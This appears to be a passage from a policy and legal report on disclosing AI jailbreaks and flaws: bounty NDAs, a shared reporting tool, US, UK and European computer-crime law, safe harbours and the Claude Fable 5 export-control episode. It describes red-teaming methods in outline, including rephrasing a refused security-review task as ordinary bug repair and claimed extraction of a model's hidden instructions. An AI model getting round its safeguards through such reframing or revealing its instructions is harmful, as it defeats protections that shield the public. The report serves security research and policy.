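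The researcher whose jailbreak works on three companies' models also has to deal with three sets of terms. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposes several ways to make this easier. Finders would submit a standard report with the information every company needs to reproduce a flaw and judge its severity, and they would follow shared rules for good-faith testing. Companies would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone affected.

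FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is an attempt to build the standard report and the shared routing. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared four forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with eight reporting systems from coordinators, public bodies and incident databases. Only three of the twelve let finders stay anonymous. Only two, CERT/CC's and Google's, asked whether the finder had published the flaw or planned to, although people who handle reports said they need to know this to prioritize them.

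The 49 experts they consulted came from 32 organisations, including AI developers, universities and bounty platforms. Some were security researchers who used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found. Finders wanted a short form, because a long one would discourage reports, while recipients wanted enough detail to act. Child-safety experts warned that if a model generates sexual images of children, a finder may break the law merely by keeping or sending the evidence. Only one of the twelve systems gave any guidance about this.

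FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool blocks the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and a finder can fill in up to 30.

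The tool then produces a report that both people and software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models the finder selected. By default the tool keeps no copy, so there is no central store of unfixed flaws for attackers to target. The report can also include the finder's plan for publication. In Longpre and colleagues' example, about an attack that extracts part of a model, the finder intends to publish within 30 days. The company can still ask her to wait, but it knows her timetable from the start.

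Longpre and colleagues worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and others on the design of FLARE-AI, and they report that several of these organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI can also send a report to a company's official email address, but the company does not have to reply. Using a common form does not change what a company's contract forbids the finder to say.

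### Different terms for biology and cyber

OpenAI and Anthropic each pay for universal jailbreaks that get past their safeguards against biological misuse. Both companies require people to apply to a private programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of the latest model with its safeguards in place. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new technique that gets detailed answers across the set, up from $15,000 in an earlier version of the program announced in 2024. It decides the amount using an internal rubric.

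Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. They also may not discuss the questions, the safeguards, the models they tested or the other participants. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely.

OpenAI (2026) made its biological bounty permanent in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must sign an NDA, but the announcement does not give its terms. The NDA for the previous edition covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that neither company's programme permits outside disclosure without express consent.

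Anthropic's terms for cyber jailbreaks are much looser. After the US government intervened over its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting techniques that get the model to help with cyberattacks. The company explained that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). The cyber column in this table follows Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description.

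| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| Publication | Only with consent, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Only with consent, even after a fix | Once the finder has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other makers | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

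Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk. Anthropic needed to show the government that it could handle reports about Fable 5, and it had faced no similar pressure over biology. Another explanation is that the cyber programme follows the customs of software security. In its general security bounty, Anthropic already supports researchers' right to publish and asks only that they coordinate the timing. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows that biological jailbreaks need to be kept secret permanently.

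Even the looser terms don't settle whether a researcher may set a deadline. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary security flaws, forbids researchers to threaten to disclose a flaw "in an irresponsible manner". A fixed deadline is a threat to publish, so whether it is allowed depends on what Anthropic considers irresponsible. Anthropic would be in a weak position to object to a reasonable deadline, because it sets its own when it reports flaws in other people's software.

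Alongside the cyber programme, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. One of its four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak scores highest on this measure if it is already public, and zero if a trusted finder has kept it confidential. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would be misleading for comparing companies, because a company whose finders had all signed NDAs could look safer than a competitor with the same weaknesses.

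### When a report falls outside the programmes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google relies on feedback buttons instead, but when the pair tried them, they received no acknowledgement and had no way to track a report. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but warns that it may take no action.

xAI's bounty programme directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several very harmful answers, among them redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

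Gleave has better access through FAR.AI's work for developers and his contacts at other companies. In his experience, the companies listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and do not promise to act. Both men have also had to go through personal contacts to get a finding to the right team, which most researchers cannot do.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are campaigning for reform and give only their side of these exchanges. One unanswered email does not show how xAI generally treats reports, and the company may have fixed the flaw without telling the person who reported it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may also avoid acknowledging reports for fear of liability, but they do not show that this happened here.

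They also go too far in claiming that people outside the biological bounties have no safe way to report such a jailbreak to a developer. Anthropic's 2024 announcement gave an email address for reporting safety problems in its current models, and OpenAI runs a separate safety bounty. But Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI shows that an address is of little use if nobody replies. A finder needs at least an acknowledgement, the name of someone responsible and a date for the next reply. Without these, she cannot tell whether the company is working on a fix, and has little reason to keep waiting.

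### What an NDA should cover

Companies have good reason to keep some of this material secret. A software exploit stops working against anyone who has installed the patch, but a model's instructions for making a dangerous pathogen remain dangerous after the company blocks the prompt that produced them. Anthropic also gives participants its test questions, which could show outsiders what information it considers most harmful. Jailbreaks often have no complete fix, so a published prompt may remain useful.

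Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could cause serious harm. They object that the NDAs continue after that danger has passed and cover more than the dangerous details. A participant who finds that a company took six months to fix a jailbreak may never be allowed to say so, even without describing the technique. Customers and regulators then have to rely on the company's account of its own safeguards, and the company has an obvious interest in making them look strong.

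The NDA can also leave other companies exposed, because it does not clearly allow a participant whose jailbreak works on a competitor's model to warn that competitor. The companies could pass on the warning themselves under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the agreement more and to publish how much they use it, because outsiders cannot currently tell.

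The terms may also discourage the people companies most want to attract. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI launched its GPT-5.5 bounty, users of the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their submissions. One wrote that the work was in his area but an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled people stay away, and only the companies know how many applicants withdraw when they see the contract.

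Some people who refuse to sign an NDA may publish the jailbreak on social media instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many already do. Others might sell it, a risk Anthropic has cited as a reason to offer well-paid, legitimate channels. If an NDA deters enough finders, it could lead to more early publication than it prevents. Nobody has measured this, but a company could test it by offering the same reward with a narrower NDA and comparing the number and quality of reports.

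Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose such an NDA. It would keep the full prompts and the harmful answers secret permanently, but let the finder describe her work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. She could also notify government bodies and any other company whose models were affected. They want companies to accept reports all year and to publish their standards for judging severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to handle the reports.

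The narrower NDA would address most of the reasons for secrecy. But the general description it allows could help attackers exploit the flaw at any company that has not yet fixed it. The finder should therefore warn every affected company before she describes the method, and the set period should start only when all of them have received the report. With those conditions, there is little reason to ban disclosure permanently.

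Until the terms change, the researcher whose jailbreak affects three companies would do better to warn all three before she signs anything, although she may then be unable to claim a reward.

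## Can someone be sued or prosecuted for finding or publishing an AI flaw?

When the researcher warns three companies about her jailbreak, she also admits to each of them in writing that she broke its terms of use. Whether she can be sued or prosecuted depends on how she found the flaw and what she does with it. The law treats gaining access to a computer, testing a product in ways its terms forbid, and publishing the results as separate acts, so someone can face legal risk for one but not another.

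No company or prosecutor appears to have taken a good-faith researcher to court for jailbreaking an AI model. The closest precedents come from ordinary software, and lawyers have to guess how a judge would apply them to jailbreak prompts.

### Gaining access

The main US law on unauthorized access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorization or by going beyond the access one has. The computer's owner can also sue, usually by showing that the intrusion cost at least $5,000 within a year.

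For years courts disagreed about whether people who were allowed to use a computer broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court answered this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't broken the Act, because he had access to the database and his reason for looking didn't matter. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The majority compared this to a gate that is either up or down, but left open in a footnote whether only a technical barrier can put information off limits or whether a contract can too.

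Someone who uses prompt injection to read a stranger's mailbox has bypassed an access barrier, much like someone who guessed the password. A jailbreak is less clear, because the researcher logs in to her own account and types into the box the company provides. The company could argue that its safeguard is a barrier to accessing the forbidden answer. She could reply that an answer is not a file, and that a model anyone can talk into answering never had a real barrier. Her argument seems stronger, but it is untested. She would be in more danger if she had extracted private training data or part of the model's weights, because the company stores that information and means to keep it from her. She wouldn't need anyone's permission to access an open-weight model running on her own computer.

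Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer.

An exemption written into the Act would protect researchers better than the department's policy, which the department can withdraw and defendants cannot enforce in court. The policy also does not bind companies that want to sue or state prosecutors. A Missouri case shows the risk of state prosecution. In 2021 a newspaper reporter found that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers. He told the state and held his story until officials had removed the data. The governor called him a hacker and demanded a prosecution,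 and four months passed before a county prosecutor declined to charge him.

It is also unclear how much AI research the federal policy covers. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, as saying the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance but still hadn't received it in January 2026. Prompt injection easily fits the definition. A jailbreak probably does too, though a prosecutor could disagree. A test for racial bias probably doesn't, because bias isn't a security flaw.

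### Breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption around a piece of software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses during the next three years (Federal Register, 2024). Security researchers won an exemption in 2015.

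In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another exemption to study the trustworthiness of AI systems. It would have covered bias and harmful answers as well as security. The Justice Department and some members of Congress wrote in favour of protecting AI research. So did the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult.

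In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused the proposed section 1201 exemption for AI security research. One reason, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, was a lack of evidence that section 1201 had deterred much research. The Register of Copyrights' other reason, quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, was that the harm came from "third-party control of online platforms". A company can close a researcher's account even if copyright law allows the research. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

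The reasoning was more useful to researchers than the result. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three common practices that, in the Office's view, do not by themselves violate section 1201:

- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a company has banned the old one
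- getting round limits on how quickly someone can send requests

A company that threatened to sue the researcher under section 1201 over her jailbreak would therefore have a weak case, although a court could still disagree with the Copyright Office. Someone who breaks encryption to study a model for bias could still be liable, because the existing exemption covers only security research.

An act that is safe under section 1201 may still violate other laws. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the CFAA when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban could face the same argument.

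*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, reported four petitions to renew the existing security exemption in the round now under way. The U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October in *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices. Security research therefore looks likely to stay exempt until October 2030.

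The Office has also grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, but its overview does not identify one for AI research. Supporters of these requests must file their first comments by 7 December 2026. Petitions closed in August, so if none of the classes covers AI research, advocates of an exemption for it will have to wait another three years.

### Testing against the terms

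For someone who only types prompts, the more immediate risk is breach of contract. Companies' terms often forbid reverse engineering and automatic data collection. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that a broad reading of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that anyone who tries to get harmful answers from a model breaks the maker's usage policy. A company's safe harbour may not protect them, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes it covers.

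Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create false accounts to test job websites for discrimination. A federal court in Washington held that they would not violate the CFAA merely by breaching the sites' terms. A company that sued for breach of contract would have to show what the breach had cost it. That would be difficult if the researcher had obtained a forbidden answer and shown it to nobody.

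A company can win a contract claim even if its computer-crime claim fails. The data company hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and an appeals court decided in 2022 that this probably did not violate the CFAA. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. Its copying was commercial and large-scale, so a company would have much less reason to sue an academic who ran a few hundred prompts.

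A company can close a researcher's account without going to court. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Losing access can end a project that follows one company's models over time.

AI companies have banned, or threatened to cut off, users who probed their models. Around the end of 2023 Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned Reid Southen, a film concept artist who had shown that its model reproduced scenes from films. In September 2024 OpenAI warned users who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning that they could lose access. Marco Figueroa, who managed a bug bounty for AI models at Mozilla, received the warning and complained that it hindered his safety testing.

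In court, OpenAI has also described prompting as hacking. After the New York Times sued it for copyright infringement, OpenAI claimed in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to hack its products, by which it meant using misleading prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce articles. OpenAI made the claim as part of its defence and did not ask for damages, but the claim suggests how a company might describe the researcher's jailbreak if relations turned hostile.

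### Publishing

Publishing a flaw can be unlawful even if finding it was lawful, for example under trade-secret law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 treats reverse engineering by itself as a proper way to learn a secret. But breaching a duty of confidence is improper, so someone who has signed an NDA is more exposed. A company might also argue that its terms of use created such a duty.

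In a trade-secret claim, the secret could be a model's weights or the hidden instructions that a company gives it. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical for allegedly using prompt injection to extract those instructions. It sued under trade-secret law, the CFAA and the DMCA, and for breach of contract. Because Pathway was a competitor, the case is weak evidence of how a company would treat an academic, but a company could bring the same four claims against one.

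Free speech is the researcher's main defence. The US First Amendment strongly protects the publication of true information, and courts seldom forbid publication in advance. *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2008) is the best-known exception in security research. Three students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a talk at the DEF CON conference about weaknesses in Boston's subway fare cards. The transport authority sued two days before the talk, and on 9 August a judge issued a temporary order that stopped it.

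The authority relied on a provision of the CFAA that bans transmitting information that damages a computer. On 19 August a second judge refused to extend the order, because he thought the provision covered code sent to a machine, not a talk given to an audience. He didn't need to decide the free-speech question. The students won only after the conference had ended. The order had also done little to keep the flaws secret, because the organisers had already given attendees the slides and the authority had put the students' confidential report in the public court file.

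Publishing a working program is legally riskier than explaining a flaw in words, because section 1201 also bans distributing tools for breaking digital locks, and the exemptions granted every three years do not cover that ban. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against a magazine that had published a program for unlocking DVDs.

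A jailbreak prompt is text that also works as a tool. If the Copyright Office is right that using one does not break a digital lock, the ban on tools for breaking such locks should not apply to it. A different law may apply to the answers the prompt produces. It is a federal crime to distribute instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them for a violent crime. A safety researcher lacks that intent, but she does not need to publish the answers and has good reason not to.

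### The United Kingdom, Germany and countries with exemptions

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, and good faith is no defence. British courts read "unauthorised" more widely than the US Supreme Court now does. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered the case of an American Express employee who had looked up customer accounts that her work did not require. It held that people with permission to use a system can still commit the offence by viewing data they have no authority to see. A British prosecutor would therefore be better placed than an American one to argue that a company's terms put some of a model's output off limits.

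Publishing is riskier there too. It is an offence to supply a program or other article while believing that someone will probably use it for computer misuse. A researcher who posts a working exploit for an unfixed flaw may find it hard to deny that belief.

Reform has been slow. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at a defence for researchers. In the House of Lords, members from several parties proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make ministers report within 12 months on whether such a defence is needed. The amendment would give researchers no immediate protection. *Policy Pulse* found that the committee examining the bill had held two sittings by 3 September 2026 without reaching it.

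German law punishes unauthorised access to specially secured data, and researchers have only narrow protection from prosecution. In 2021, a programmer working for a customer of the software company Modern Solution found a password stored in readable form inside the company's program. The password opened a database with information on about 700,000 shoppers. He reported the problem, but a court fined him €3,000 in January 2024, and a higher court upheld the conviction that November.

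The justice ministry had just published a draft law that would have helped people like him by exempting anyone who entered a system to find a vulnerability and report it to the operator, the maker or the federal cybersecurity agency, if the access was necessary. The governing coalition collapsed days later and the draft lapsed. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty.

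Belgium has had a statutory exemption since February 2023. Researchers there may look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent if they have no harmful or fraudulent intent and do no more than necessary. They must promptly tell the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, and they need the centre's agreement before they publish.

Portugal added an exemption for security researchers to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities and improve security, and may earn no more than normal professional pay. They must report any vulnerability immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and they have ten days after it is fixed to delete any data they obtained. Phishing and attacks that overload a system remain illegal. Latvia may follow, as *Policy Pulse* lists a draft amendment to the country's cybersecurity law.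 The defence ministry took comments on the draft until 28 August 2026.

These exemptions protect researchers better than the US policy does, because courts must apply them and a change of minister does not remove them. Belgium's publication rule has a serious drawback, though, because the finder gives up the threat to publish and has to trust the centre to press a company that is slow to fix the flaw. The exemptions also address crimes of unauthorised access, which are the smaller worry for someone who jailbreaks a model through her own account, and they do not stop the company from closing that account.

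### What a safe harbour can and cannot do

A company's safe harbour works by giving permission. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* recommends that an organisation state clearly that it considers good-faith research authorised and will not take legal action over it. Because the CFAA depends on authorisation, a written statement like this would also make it hard for a prosecutor to prove that the researcher had entered without permission.

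Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), proposed two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical one, it would not suspend their accounts for such work. Researchers are more likely to be suspended than sued. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualified, so that companies did not choose their own critics, and researchers could appeal against a suspension. Longpre and Appel later added a useful default, that a company should take no legal action unless it has evidence that the researcher broke its rules.

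In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) offered its customers a ready-made commitment called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it recognise good-faith AI research as authorised and agree not to take legal action over it. They give researchers limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, so that the terms don't forbid tests the company has invited. They also promise to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised work, though the announcement doesn't commit them to paying legal costs.

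Companies can choose whether to make this promise, and it covers only AI systems they own or control. For example, Anthropic could permit researchers to test Claude on its own website, but not inside another company's code editor. The researcher whose jailbreak affects three companies would need a safe harbour from each. The table shows what one safe harbour could do for her.

| Who might act against her | Effect of one company's safe harbour |
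|---|---|
| That company | It gives up its claims if she keeps to the conditions |
| The other two companies | None |
| Federal or state prosecutors | It does not bind them, but makes unauthorised access harder to prove |
| People whose private data she saw | None on their claims |
| Prosecutors in a case about illegal images | None, because permission is no defence |

The conditions can be narrow. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* excludes research done for extortion, so a finder who asks for money for silence loses protection. It advises researchers to ask first when they are unsure whether something is allowed. Anthropic's disclosure policy for ordinary security flaws, as CyberScoop describes it, permits only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. If a company applied that limit to jailbreaks, a single success might be enough, and the many attempts needed to measure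 a success rate might break the rules. A safe harbour for AI should explicitly allow such measurement.

Companies that pass reports to one another rely on a different protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects organisations from liability when they share information for cybersecurity purposes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the Act may not cover reports of non-security flaws. In September 2026 Congress extended the protection only until 11 December, so company lawyers have little certainty even about security flaws.

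### When good intent is no defence

Someone testing an image generator may cause it to produce sexual images of children, and even keeping them as evidence may be illegal. US prosecutors do not have to prove a bad motive, and there is no general exception for research. They must generally prove that the person knew what she possessed, so Longpre and colleagues are slightly imprecise in classing this as a strict-liability case.

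Federal law gives people accused of possessing such images a narrow defence. It applies to someone who had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. A researcher who collected twenty outputs to show that a flaw was repeatable would not qualify.

US law is less settled on images that are entirely synthetic. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin held that the Constitution protected a man's possession of obscene AI-generated images at home. The judge let charges of producing and distributing such images go ahead, and the government appealed the possession ruling. In the UK, possession is an offence if the image looks like a photograph, whether or not a real child was involved.

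Saving the output and sending it to the maker, as finders are usually advised to do, is dangerous here. She should stop the test, keep no copies and contact a hotline that is allowed to handle the material, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK. She can report that the safeguard failed without attaching the image.

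A Stanford project showed that researchers can study the problem without collecting the images. In 2023 David Thiel looked for abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, by comparing the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material. A Canadian child-protection centre helped to confirm about 1,000 matches. This method works for images that authorities already know, but not for new ones that a model creates.

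In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to test directly whether a model can produce such images. That would help the authorised organisations but not an independent researcher who finds the problem by accident.

### Does legal risk keep researchers silent?

People who stay silent leave no record, so most of the evidence comes from asking researchers what they would do. NTIA published the best-known survey in December 2016. Of 414 security researchers, 92 per cent said they generally coordinated with the maker in some way, and 60 per cent said fear of legal action might stop them from doing so. Only 15 per cent expected payment. Those who had published without coordinating mostly said they did so because their expectations, especially about communication, had not been met.

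The respondents were volunteers, and the survey predates both the Justice Department's policy and today's AI models. It also recorded what might deter people, not how often they had withheld a finding. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), by Omer Akgul and colleagues, found that communication problems such as unanswered reports were the largest difficulty. But its participants were already working in bounty programmes, where companies had invited them to test, so it would have missed the people whom legal risk deters most.

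Some legal threats have silenced researchers for a while, even without a court ruling. In 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music copy protection after the recording industry warned in a letter that he could be sued under the DMCA. He and his colleagues went to court, the industry said it had never intended to sue, and the researchers presented the work four months later. The Boston students, by contrast, never gave their talk.

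The evidence about AI is thinner. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry coalition, told the Copyright Office that the many signatures on an open letter for a safe harbour showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". Signatures show that people are worried, but not that they have abandoned any work. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, summarising the case made by Longpre and others, writes, without giving a count, that many researchers don't report flaws at all or tell only one of the affected developers. Confusion about where to send a report would produce the same behaviour, so legal fear may explain only part of it.

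The Copyright Office found too little evidence that section 1201 had deterred people. It asked only about that section, so it would not have counted someone who feared losing her account or being sued for breach of contract. Legal risk probably suppresses some AI research, but nobody knows how much.

### The Microsoft releases

Critics of legal threats often also claim that threats push people to publish without warning. They had a prominent example in April 2026, when a researcher using the names Nightmare Eclipse and Chaotic Eclipse began publishing working exploits for six flaws in Windows and its security components. Expert Insights' *Six Windows Zero-Days Dropped Without Warning Show the Cracks in Coordinated Disclosure* (2026) reports that the researcher released them over about six weeks and shared none with Microsoft first. The security firm Huntress confirmed that attackers used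 at least three within days.

Microsoft first responded in late May. It condemned the releases and suggested that it could bring cases against people who enable cybercrime, according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases never justifiable as researcher threatens more*. Secure Blink's *Microsoft warns of legal action after researcher publishes Defender and BitLocker zero-day* reports that the warning mentioned criminal referrals by the company's Digital Crimes Unit and drew mounting criticism. The researcher's account on GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, disappeared.

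Publishing the exploits was probably not a crime in the United States. Prosecutors charging the researcher with helping attackers would have to show that the help was intentional, and recklessness would not normally be enough. But courts are less sympathetic to working code for unfixed flaws than to a talk, and an explicit wish to hurt Microsoft's customers could change the case.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the six releases as an example of what happens when companies overreach with legal threats or go back on good-faith commitments. Microsoft's public warning came after the releases, so it cannot have caused them, though an earlier private threat could have. Broken trust is a more plausible cause. Paganini (2026), in *Microsoft Calls the Zero-Day Dumps Irresponsible. The Researcher Says Microsoft Started It*, reports the researcher's complaint that Microsoft had ignored them first. That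 is one side of a bitter dispute, and even a legitimate grievance would not justify exposing Windows users to attack.

The case shows that a legal threat achieves little once exploits are public. Attackers already had the code, and the researcher was threatening to release more. The legal threat may also have discouraged other people who found Windows flaws from reporting them to Microsoft under their own names. A finder who publishes under a pseudonym is harder to sue, but the maker also has more trouble reaching them before the next release.

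Legal threats and neglect therefore seem to have different effects. The NTIA survey and Felten's case support the claim that threats keep finders silent. The survey and the Microsoft researcher's account link publication without warning to makers that did not answer finders or did not keep them informed. Companies will adopt HackerOne's safe harbour at different times, so researchers could test this by comparing reports and unannounced publications before and after each company joined, and recording how quickly it replied to finders. If neglect is the main cause of unannounced publication, a promise not to sue will do little to reduce it at a company that still leaves reports unanswered.

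## What happened when a report about Claude Fable 5 went to the US government?

In June 2026, Amazon confidentially told the US government that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Within about a day, Anthropic had switched off the model worldwide. The report had a much larger effect than the Windows exploits, which did harm because someone published them.

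| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| By 11 June | A well-known jailbreaker claims in public to have broken Fable 5's safeguards |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, describes his researchers' finding to senior officials |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
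| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra classifiers, or filters, to block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

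The public claim came from someone using the name Pliny the Liberator, who said his team had obtained exploit code and the model's hidden instructions, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Faces Jailbreak Claims and Security Concerns*. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports Anthropic's reply that his examples did not show a real bypass of its core safeguards. The government acted in response to Amazon's separate report.

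Jassy seems to have raised the matter almost by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

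The Commerce Department's letter required Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules treat access by a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut everyone out. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers not designed for models people use over the internet.

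### Did Amazon tell Anthropic first?

Amazon probably notified Anthropic before Jassy's calls, but the sources do not settle it. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and place this before the calls, without giving a date. Three days before their account appeared, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first made contact.

By the night of 12 June, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the government's order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic had privately asked for her opinion of the report, and that nobody expected an export control. Anthropic therefore seems to have had the report before the government acted, though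 not necessarily before the government heard of it.

If Amazon began testing after the release, as Herrera and Nolan's account implies, Anthropic had at most about two days' notice before Jassy spoke to officials. Google Project Zero gives vendors 7 days even for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

It is also unclear whether Amazon volunteered the finding. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice about security risks.

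### How serious was the finding?

Moussouris, who thought she was the only outside expert to have read the report, describes the researchers' method. They used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did much the same work when they presented the task as an ordinary repair. In several manual steps, they then turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses.

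Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work that the model ought to do. She argued that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter opposing the controls on the grounds that other companies' models could review code in the same way. Most signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about the other models than about the finding.

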